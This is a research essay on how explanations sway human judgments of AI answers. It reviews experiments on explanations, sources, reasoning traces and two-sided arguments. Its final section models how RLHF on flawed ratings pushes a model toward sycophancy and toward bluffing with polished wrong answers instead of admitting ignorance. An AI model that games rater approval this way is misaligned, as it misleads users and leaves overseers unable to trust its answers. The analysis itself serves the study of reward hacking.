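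Pictures of brains do not seem to have the same effect. An early study found that they made scientific claims seem more credible, but Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried to build on that finding and failed. They then ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and concluded, in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, that the pictures had little or no influence. Farah and Hook (2013) reviewed the evidence in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* and reached a similar conclusion.

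#### Why irrelevant detail might appeal

It is often sensible to prefer explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes, since many good scientific explanations do. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) asked 82 people which methods would help to investigate various findings. They mostly chose methods from the same field or the one just below it, so they had a fairly accurate idea of how the sciences relate to each other. The mistake people made in the earlier experiments was to treat a feature of many good explanations as a sign that the one in front of them was good.

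Weisberg and colleagues list other features of explanations that people like for similar reasons. People prefer explanations that are longer, cite more causes, or name the phenomenon, even if the name adds no information. They also rate abstracts in biology and social science more highly when the abstracts contain bogus mathematics.

Prior beliefs can matter as much as any of this. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants considered the study sound and its neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with their beliefs, but judged an otherwise identical study harshly when the result did not.

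### How explaining a claim makes it seem true

Irrelevant detail makes an explanation more attractive, but an explanation can raise confidence in a claim even without it. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. In an early example, described in *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have done something, such as contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but they thought it more likely after explaining it. In another experiment, people who had explained a theory still had more confidence in it a week later.

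A common account is that explaining a hypothesis brings supporting reasons to mind, which people then recall easily when they judge how likely it is. Koehler proposed a somewhat different process, in which people temporarily assume the hypothesis is true in order to explain it. This assumption affects what evidence they look for and how they interpret anything ambiguous. If the hypothesis fits the evidence well, they become more confident in it without asking whether another would fit equally well.

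Probability theory shows why that last question matters. For a hypothesis H, a rival R and some evidence E,

P(H given E) / P(R given E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given R)]

Suppose two diseases each produce a certain rash in 90% of patients. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the rash does not help to decide between them. Someone who has adopted one diagnosis as a frame considers only the 90% for that disease, so the rash seems like good support for it.

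If this account is right, considering an alternative should reduce the bias. In several experiments, people did become less biased after also explaining the opposite outcome. Hirt and Markman found that explaining any plausible alternative worked, even if it was not the opposite, because people then began to think of further alternatives themselves. How well this worked depended partly on how plausible they found the alternative.

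#### Judging someone else's answer

People in these experiments wrote the explanations themselves, but a rater only reads them. Koehler argued that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it, which would include following someone else's argument closely. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people judged another person's answer without seeing an argument for it.

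Koehler and Harvey (1997, *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*) asked people to identify countries from their outlines and a few facts, such as area and population. The guessers got 32% right and on average gave their guesses a 38% chance of being correct. Other people who saw the same clues and guesses put the chance at 50%, and were worse at telling right guesses from wrong ones. Koehler and Harvey's explanation is that the guessers had considered other countries before choosing and still had them in mind, while the people judging them started from a single candidate.

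Asking the judges to first write down another possible country made no difference, and they still averaged 52%. Naming an alternative may not be enough, since Hirt and Markman's participants had to explain theirs. The gap between guessers and judges was much smaller when the guesses were dates of historical events, and it reversed in a task where people tried to control an outcome. Judging another person's answer is therefore riskiest when there are many possible answers and the alternatives do not come to mind easily.

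Seeing someone else's answer first can also make people more confident in it. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, had students estimate the dates of historical events either before or after seeing another person's estimate. Those who saw it first gave estimates closer to it, then took this closeness as a sign that the other person was right. They were more confident in the other person's estimate than students who had made their own first, although by then both groups had the same information. A rater who reads an answer before attempting the question is in the same position as the students who saw the other estimate first.

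Judging whether a claim is true can itself affect what people believe. In an experiment reported in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?* (Mikell and Powell, 2022), people took a true-or-false history quiz, knowing that some statements were false. One false statement was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. People who had seen false statements like this were later slightly less inclined to believe facts that contradicted them, such as the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The effect was about a third as large as when the researchers presented the false statements as facts, and it was larger in a second experiment. Oddly, the main test in the first experiment did not show that people believed the quiz statements themselves more than statements they had not seen.

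Asking people to justify their judgments does not reliably improve those judgments. In one experiment, people who gave reasons for their ratings of analogies rated the analogies as sounder than people who gave none, and were worse at distinguishing superficial similarities from real ones.

### The argumentative theory of reasoning

All this makes people look like poor judges of reasons. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose that reasoning evolved for argument, so that people could persuade others and judge attempts to persuade them. They argue that psychologists have misunderstood its purpose, which most people assume is to help individuals find the truth and make better decisions.

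People depend on what others tell them but risk being misled. Speakers gain by finding arguments for their own side, so we should expect them to be biased and to stop at the first argument that seems good enough. Listeners gain by accepting good arguments and rejecting bad ones. If they accepted everything, speakers could exploit them, and if they rejected everything, speakers would have no reason to argue. The theory therefore predicts that people will be more discerning when they evaluate others' arguments than when they produce their own.

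#### Groups that find the right answer

Some of the best evidence comes from groups. The Wason selection task, a classic logic problem, uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides might read A, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. The right choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9% of people working alone solved the problem, compared with 75% of groups.

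This might happen because the person with the right answer gives the best argument, or because that person is the most confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. In one of their problems, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one.

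Most people reply that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way. If she is married, she is looking at an unmarried man, and if she is not, a married man is looking at her.

In the first two experiments, people answered such problems alone and then read an argument against their answer, with no sign of how confident its author was. Many of those who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. People who had been very sure of their answer were as likely to change their minds as those who had been unsure.

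In two further experiments, one with adults and one with ten-year-olds, people solved problems alone and then in groups. A member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many participants then solved new problems of the same kind by themselves, so they had understood the argument rather than just trusting the person who made it. The strong form is false for problems like these, because people accept a correct answer with a sound argument over a confident wrong one.

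#### Rejecting one's own argument

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people judge others' arguments more strictly than their own. Participants solved logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other people, but one was their own. Among those who did not notice the trick, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier.

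To make the swap believable, the researchers also told participants that they had originally given a different answer. Some participants may therefore have rejected their own argument out of loyalty to an answer they wrongly thought was theirs, much as people in advice experiments stay close to their first estimate. But loyalty alone would not explain why participants became more discerning as well as stricter, rejecting their own arguments for wrong answers more often than those for right ones.

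This seems to conflict with the experiment on countries, where people were worse at judging someone else's guess than the guesser was. The results probably differ because Koehler and Harvey's judges saw no argument. They could only consider whether a named country seemed to fit the clues, whereas Trouche and colleagues' participants could look for a mistake in the reasoning.

#### How far these results extend

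The Wilson Quarterly (2011) summarised Mercier and Sperber's theory by saying that better arguments will win out over time in groups. The experiments support this only for problems with a demonstrably right answer. A published commentary on the theory also objected that some of the studies it relies on test whether people can assess an argument's structure, and others whether they can assess its content. People who are good at one may not be good at the other, because a reader who knows nothing about the subject can see that a conclusion doesn't follow, but usually needs outside knowledge to notice that a premise is false.

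The arguments for wrong answers may also have been easy to resist because nobody skilled had worked on them. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that skill in arguing matters, since arguing for the truth helped human advisors much more than it helped AI models. However, the questions were also harder to settle by logic alone.

### When the listener can check the argument

Good arguments tend to win when listeners can check each step and have a reason to do so. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, set out more exact conditions for groups. The members must agree on the rules that apply, such as those of arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Those who are wrong must understand the rules well enough to recognise a correct solution. The member who is right needs the ability, motivation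 and time to demonstrate the solution to the others.

The problem about Paul and Linda meets all these conditions. It has only two cases, and the listener can check both without trusting the speaker. A novice reading an explanation that mentions frontal lobe circuitry cannot tell whether the circuitry is relevant, so they have to judge the explanation by how such explanations usually sound.

But people may accept a bad explanation even when they are able to check it. The explanation "people make more mistakes when judging what others know" merely restates the curse of knowledge, as anyone can see from the text alone, yet participants in most of these studies gave such explanations positive marks on average. They had no stake in the result and nobody was disagreeing with them, whereas people in the group experiments faced someone who thought they were wrong.

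The kind of motivation matters too. Scurich and Shniderman's participants had plenty of motivation, but they used it to find fault with results they disliked. People motivated this way will miss errors in an argument for a conclusion they like, even when they would catch the same errors in an argument for one they dislike. Disagreement helps a group partly because each side has a reason to examine arguments the other would accept without checking.

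A reader can check every stated step of an argument and still miss an error of omission. In the earlier argument that 221 is prime, every step is true, so a reader who repeats the divisions will find no mistake and may become more confident. To reject the argument, the reader has to notice that it omits division by 13. Koehler's account suggests that this is hard because someone who has adopted the argument's frame checks how well its steps fit the conclusion and does not look for what is missing. A reader who has already worked out that 13 × 17 = 221, or who hears it from someone else, will reject the argument at once.

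## How AI explanations change the acceptance of right and wrong answers

People who solved logic problems in groups did well because they could check one another's arguments. Researchers test whether AI explanations help in the same way by showing people right and wrong AI answers, with and without explanations, and counting how many of each they accept. If explanations help people check answers, people should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but if explanations only make answers more attractive, people should accept more of both.

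In some of these experiments, participants use the AI's answer as advice and then give their own answer. In others, they judge whether the AI's answer is right or how plausible it is, as a rater does. Jones and colleagues found that people can be more discerning when they judge an advisor than when they use its advice, so results from the advice experiments may not apply to raters.

### People who use an AI's advice

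Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it does not help them notice its errors.

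Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to classify beer reviews or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the admission test for US law schools. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, it was an argument of a sentence or two. The arguments for the right options came from a test-preparation book, and one of the researchers wrote those for the wrong options in the same style.

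Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. But explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy can hide this effect because the AI was wrong about only 8 of the 50 beer reviews, so a one-point gain in participants' accuracy on the reviews it got right would offset a five-point loss on the ones it got wrong.

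The paper's abstract says that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation "regardless of its correctness". On the book reviews, however, people did about 5% better on the AI's wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on this task. Participants also learned the right answer after each review, so they may have come to rely on the AI less.

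Participants' opinions of the explanations did not reliably show whether the explanations helped. When a person had chosen or written the explanations, 70% of participants called the AI's help useful on the beer reviews, 65% on the book reviews and 63% on the logic questions. When participants saw only an answer and a confidence score, the figures were 57%, 49% and 45%. Yet participants with explanations were not significantly more accurate.

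### Sources and contradictions in a chatbot's answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with text from language models. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants read a response to each question from an AI called Theta, then gave their own answer. Theta was right half the time, but participants did not know this and got no feedback. Its responses came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The last column below shows discriminability, calculated from the agreement rates.

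| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| With explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

Discriminability is negative for bare answers because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, and wrong answers to such questions tend to look more plausible than right ones. Averaged over responses with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 70% to 79% and with wrong answers from 73% to 80%, so people did not get noticeably better at telling them apart.

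Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they did not. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on a question. They may have been more careful anyway, and they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so the result may not hold for a model that invents its sources.

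Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers included evidence against the answer. In one, about Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 70% of these three answers, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Most people therefore still accepted an answer they could have rejected using the text alone. The contradictions may not be the only reason for the lower agreement, since they arose naturally in just three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

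People may notice contradictions in an AI's answers more often if they think of it as a machine. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people videos under five minutes long that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In their follow-up study of 604 people, those who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent responses.

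### Scoring an answer instead of using it

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each response justified its answer well. Responses with an explanation scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. A right answer without an explanation or sources scored only 2.58. That low score is reasonable, since a bare answer offers no justification. But if a developer used these ratings as a reward, a wrong answer with an explanation would receive a much higher reward than a right answer without one.

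Adding sources slightly widened the gap in these ratings between right and wrong answers. With both an explanation and sources, right answers scored 5.99 and wrong ones 5.44.

#### How sure people are that an answer is right

A more direct test is to ask people how likely an answer is to be correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with 301 people and three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o). The questions were multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, and each participant saw 40 of them with the model's answer and explanation. The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and did not show to participants.

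Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a judge gives a randomly picked right answer more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% to 60%, while the models' own confidence scored 75% to 78%. Under the formula for comparisons between two answers, these scores equal a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4 for people and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models. The models' internal probabilities held a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

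In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for short ones. Other responses gave only the answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference the researchers attributed to chance.

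People responded strongly to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the model's wording matched its internal confidence, to simulate a model that sounds sure only when that confidence is high. In these ratings, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the model's accuracy.

This seems to conflict with the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, in which hedges based on a model's uncertainty did not help people. Poorer uncertainty estimates in the puzzle experiment probably explain the difference, since its model was wrong almost as often overall as when it was unsure.

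Better judgments about the AI did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve participants' own accuracy, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which alternative is right. A user needs to know the right alternative, but a rater who only has to approve or reject an answer does not.

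### Exam problems that participants could not solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely matches an approve-or-reject rating. The problems were in mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from a highly competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Each judged whether eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, were correct. Participants earned 25 cents on top of their basic pay for each correct judgment.

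The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only:** participants saw the problem and the model's answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** they also saw the text that the model had generated while working towards its answer.
- **Summary:** a second model condensed the reasoning trace to less than 250 words.
- **One-sided defence:** another model wrote an explanation of why the answer was correct, whether or not it was.
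- **Two-sided explanation:** that same model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

According to the abstract, reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness", and the two-sided explanation was the only condition that really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The results are less clear. The last two columns, discriminability and criterion, are calculated from the paper's acceptance rates.

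| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66% | 51% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided defence | 74% | 58% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

With a reasoning trace, people accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often and wrong answers no more often. With a one-sided defence, they accepted right answers 14 points more often and wrong answers 4 points more often. Acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, so the explanations seem to have carried some information about correctness. People also became more willing to accept answers in general (a lower criterion), but with a trace, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discriminability) improved enough that they accepted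 no more wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of *accepted* answers that were wrong, whereas the false positive rate is the share of *wrong* answers that people accepted. False trust was highest, at 47%, when people saw only the answer, and was between 41% and 44% in the other four conditions. In a footnote, they acknowledge this and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge. Their introduction nevertheless says that traces and explanations significantly increased false trust compared with seeing only an answer.

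#### Which differences are larger than chance

With 25 people in each condition, every acceptance rate in the table has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The paper's significance tests compare each condition with the two-sided explanation. None compares a trace, summary or defence with the answer alone, so the tests cannot show that these explanations made people accept more answers, right or wrong.

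A simple calculation from the published rates suggests that the increase in right answers accepted is borderline significant, with p-values of about 0.03 for the trace and 0.04 for the defence. The evidence would be weaker after correcting for multiple comparisons and for each person judging several answers. The four-point increase in wrong answers accepted with a defence is well within chance, and the rise in d′ from 0.16 to 0.57 could also be chance. The experiment is too small to establish that traces help, but it offers no good evidence that they increase the acceptance of wrong answers.

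The evidence for two-sided explanations is somewhat better. In the paper's main statistical model, they led to more accurate judgments than answers alone (p = 0.032) and to fewer wrong answers accepted than one-sided defences did (p = 0.017). But in the paper's simpler comparisons of the same rates, the margins of error include zero difference. For accuracy, the estimated gain over answers alone is 7 points, with a range from a loss of 3 to a gain of 17.

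The results also do not show that two-sided explanations are better than reasoning traces. People's judgments were right about 60% of the time with either. They accepted 47% of wrong answers with two-sided explanations and 54% with reasoning traces, but the difference was not significant. The d′ values imply that people choosing between a right answer and a wrong one would have picked the right one about 65% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 54% of the time with answers alone. Two-sided explanations may still be preferable where approving a wrong answer would do serious harm, if a larger study confirms that people accept fewer wrong answers with them.

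It is also unclear how the arguments against an answer helped. In the paper's example, the model had correctly evaluated an integral. The arguments against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a quantity, with no evidence that the model had made them. Objections like these can be written for any answer, so they may have helped mainly by reminding people that the answer could be wrong. Consistent with this, one-sided defences lowered the criterion, but it stayed at its level for bare answers when arguments against the answer were included.

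#### Explanations that people found helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided defences, 72% of the two-sided explanations, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. The defences scored highest even though a different model wrote them, with no access to how the first model reached its answers. The traces, which scored lowest, did come from the model that gave the answers, although earlier research has found that traces do not always reflect a model's reasoning either.

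From the rates that Palod and colleagues report, we can calculate how often answers were wrong when people did or did not find the explanation helpful. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, 45% of the answers were wrong, compared with 56% when they did not. For one-sided defences, the figures were 49% and 53%. A trace that seemed unhelpful was therefore a modest sign of a wrong answer, but defences seemed about equally helpful whether the answer was right or wrong. This may be because a model that is struggling with a problem writes a visibly worse trace, while a model told to defend an answer can always write a tidy argument.

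### Arguments about everyday situations

People might be harder to sway on subjects they know well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 questions about everyday life, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The researchers paired each question with its correct answer (the bedroom, in this example) and with one incorrect answer, making 200 question-answer pairs. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote one argument that the answer was plausible and another that it was implausible.

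People saw each answer with the supporting argument, the opposing argument or both, and rated it from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). Five people rated each combination, giving 3,000 ratings. The researchers compared these with 1,000 ratings of the same answers without arguments from an earlier study. The table averages the results for the two question sets.

| Arguments shown | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Gap |
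|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of incorrect answers by almost half a point, as the weak form predicts. More surprisingly, they lowered the ratings of correct answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that this happens because people expect others to say no more than they need to. If someone argues that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio, the listener may begin to doubt that it is obvious.

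The strong form of the claim fails on average, because an incorrect answer with an argument in its favour (2.84) still scored well below a correct answer without one (4.23). But a correct answer with an argument against it scored 3.00, only slightly above the incorrect answer with an argument in its favour, so in that case the claim comes closer to holding.

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect answers, which would make the ratings a weaker training signal. Some of this narrowing may be due to a difference in raters, since the ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study. If the new raters generally avoided the ends of the scale, that would also narrow the gap. But it would not explain why arguments against incorrect answers lowered those answers' ratings even further, so the arguments clearly had some effect of their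 own.

Unlike in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer arguments did not have noticeably more influence. The arguments here were fairly similar in form and accompanied answers that people could judge for themselves. Seventeen AI models that rated the same answers also changed their ratings in response to the arguments.

Two-sided arguments did not help people judge everyday situations. They lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.7 points and left those of incorrect answers almost unchanged. In the experiment with exam problems, people who saw only an answer could barely tell right from wrong, so reading both sides could do little harm to their judgment. People judging everyday situations already had a good sense of which answer was right, and the arguments gave them reasons to doubt it. The tasks also differed, since people judged whether the exam answers were correct but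 rated how plausible the everyday ones were.

### When checking is worth the effort

An explanation can only help people to check an answer if they use it for that. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treats this as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Suppose a judge thinks an answer has a chance *q* of being wrong, a check would expose an error with probability *v*, and catching an error is worth *b* to the judge. Checking is then worthwhile if its cost, *k*, is low enough:

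q × v × b > k

A good explanation can make an answer easier to check while also making a check seem unnecessary. Suppose catching an error is worth five minutes of a rater's time, the rater thinks 30% of answers are wrong, and a check would expose 90% of errors. The expected benefit of a check is then 0.3 × 0.9 × 5, or 1.35 minutes, so the rater will not do a check that takes three minutes. An explanation that points to the relevant passage and cuts the check to one minute makes it worthwhile. But if the same explanation also convinces the rater that the chance of an error is only 15%, the expected benefit falls to about 0.7 minutes, and the rater accepts the answer without checking.

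In Vasconcelos's experiments, people used explanations on harder tasks, where working without them would have taken more effort, and accepted fewer of the AI's errors. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more errors. A bonus for doing the task properly also reduced reliance on wrong answers. People gave up some of their payment for an AI with clearer explanations. Vasconcelos concludes that relying too much on an AI is partly a strategic choice, so changes in pay or working conditions could reduce it.

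This may help to explain why explanations had so little effect in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. People took about 17 seconds to classify a review, and anyone could check the AI's verdict by reading the review, so highlighted words saved them little work. Incentives may be one reason why explanations seemed to improve people's judgment more in the experiment with exam problems than in the one by Kim and colleagues. Participants in the exam experiment gained or lost money with each judgment, while Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount however well they did. However, the questions were also very different.

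#### Explanations that allow a check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify an AI's answer, regardless of how well they describe the model's reasoning. According to Fok, the explanations in many studies did not allow such checks, and in most tasks no kind of explanation makes checking easy. This would account for the mixed results in the field.

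In the formula's terms, Fok argues that *v* is often close to zero. The explanation of the answer about Brazil had a high *v* because a reader could divide one population by the other. An explanation of a doctor's diagnosis might list the patient's real symptoms, but a reader without medical training could not tell whether they point to that disease or another. Links to sources raise *v* for facts that someone has written down, which fits their better performance in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. They help less with reasoning that no source contains.

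The results for reasoning traces suggest that Fok's claim may be slightly too strong. Participants mostly could not solve the exam problems and would have found it hard to check a long derivation. Yet they seemed to judge somewhat better with a trace, perhaps because they noticed when the reasoning looked confused. Noticing confusion helps even when readers cannot verify the answer, as long as confused reasoning tends to accompany wrong answers. But a clear-looking trace is easier to fake than a calculation the reader can repeat. If a model learned to write a smooth trace for every answer, it would still make errors, and readers could no longer use confused reasoning to spot them.

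### What the judge already knows

How much people know about a subject affects both how much they need an explanation and how well they can check it. Before each answer, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who said they could not had almost nothing to go on except what the AI gave them. They judged answers correctly 47% of the time with only an answer, 51% with a one-sided defence, 57% with a two-sided explanation or a summary, and 59% with a reasoning trace.

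People who said they knew the answer immediately judged correctly 80% of the time with no explanation, and no more often with any kind of explanation. With a trace or a two-sided explanation, they were right a little over 60% of the time. Explanations may have led some knowledgeable people to doubt a sound judgment, as the arguments about everyday situations did. But people assessed their own knowledge, the groups contained different people and problems, and the paper does not test whether these differences are larger than chance would produce.

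If the pattern is real, the same explanation could improve one rater's judgments and worsen another's. A rater who can solve the problem might judge more accurately by choosing an answer before reading the model's explanation, while a rater who can't would lose useful information by ignoring it.

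## What training does with ratings that favour plausible answers

To see what training does with a rater's habits, consider an invented rater who approves five kinds of answer at the following rates:

| Answer | Approved |
|---|---|
| Correct and polished | 85% |
| Correct and plain | 65% |
| Wrong and polished | 60% |
| Wrong and plain | 30% |
| "I cannot tell" | 10% |

The rater prefers every correct answer to every wrong one, so the strong form of the worry, that raters prefer plausible wrong answers to correct ones, is false here. But the effect of training still depends on whether the model can solve the question.

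If the model can solve the question, it can give all five kinds of answer, and the correct, polished one earns the most approval. A model that has been arguing well for wrong answers gains 25 points by getting them right. If the model can't solve the question, it can give only the last three kinds, barring a lucky guess. A polished error then earns six times as much approval as an admission of ignorance, so training teaches the model to bluff.

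Suppose the model can solve half of the questions. Before training, it answers those correctly but plainly. On the rest, it answers "I don't know" half the time and gives a plain wrong answer the other half. After training, it gives a polished answer to every question.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong answers | 25% | 50% |
| Admissions of ignorance | 25% | 0% |
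| Approval of all answers | 42.5% | 72.5% |
| Approval of wrong answers (false positive rate) | 30% | 60% |

Approval has risen by 30 points, although the model solves no more questions than before. Ten of those points come from presenting correct answers better, which may be a real improvement, and the other 20 come from the questions it can't solve.

A somewhat better rater would not prevent this. If the rater approved 40% of polished errors instead of 60%, it would still approve them more often than plain errors or admissions. Training would favour honesty on these questions only if the rater approved admissions more often than polished errors.

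Even on questions the model can solve, training favours correctness only if polishing answers doesn't make them less accurate. Suppose the model has room either to work carefully and give a plain answer that is always right, or to write a polished answer that is right a quarter of the time. The careful method gets 65% approval, while the polished one gets 0.25 × 85% + 0.75 × 60%, or about 66%. Training would favour the method that is usually wrong, even though this rater prefers any correct answer to any wrong one.

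If approval of polished wrong answers rises to 70% and the other rates stay the same, the strong form is true, because a polished wrong answer beats a plain correct one by five points. Training still leads the model to polished correct answers when it can write them, since their 85% approval rate remains the highest. But some correct answers are hard to make attractive, perhaps because the evidence is messy or the user believes the opposite. On those questions, training would replace correct answers the model already gives with wrong ones.

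### Optimising an imperfect reward

How far training moves a model depends on how hard the developer pushes for reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the usual procedure, in which the model seeks high reward but pays a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. The best trade-off between the two has a simple form:

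share of an answer after training ∝ share before training × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". β measures how much the reward counts relative to the penalty, so a larger β means more pressure to increase the reward.

We can apply this to a question that the model in the first example cannot solve, using the approval rates (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) as rewards. Suppose the model at first gives a polished wrong answer only 10% of the time.

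| Answer | Before training | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and polished | 10% | 43% | 81% | 99% |
| Wrong and plain | 40% | 39% | 16% | 1% |
| "I cannot tell" | 50% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Average approval | 23% | 39% | 54% | 60% |

The rater is the same in every column. More pressure alone turns an occasional bluff into the model's standard reply.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the answers the model would have given before training, those that show the behaviour have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than those that don't. So training pressure amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create one. When the reward comes from people's preferences, the bias must come from their feedback. The size of the change also depends on how much the model's behaviour varies before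 training. If a model knows the answer and almost never gives a wrong one, training has very little to amplify, which is another reason to expect most of the damage on questions the model can't solve.

A reward can also be right on average and still mislead when answers are optimised heavily against it. This is *over-optimisation* of a proxy, a measure that stands in for what the developer wants. A simple example is best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose half of the model's answers are correct, and each correct answer scores 0.7. Of the wrong answers, 95% score 0.4, but 5% are persuasive enough to score 0.9. Wrong answers then average 0.425, far below the correct ones.

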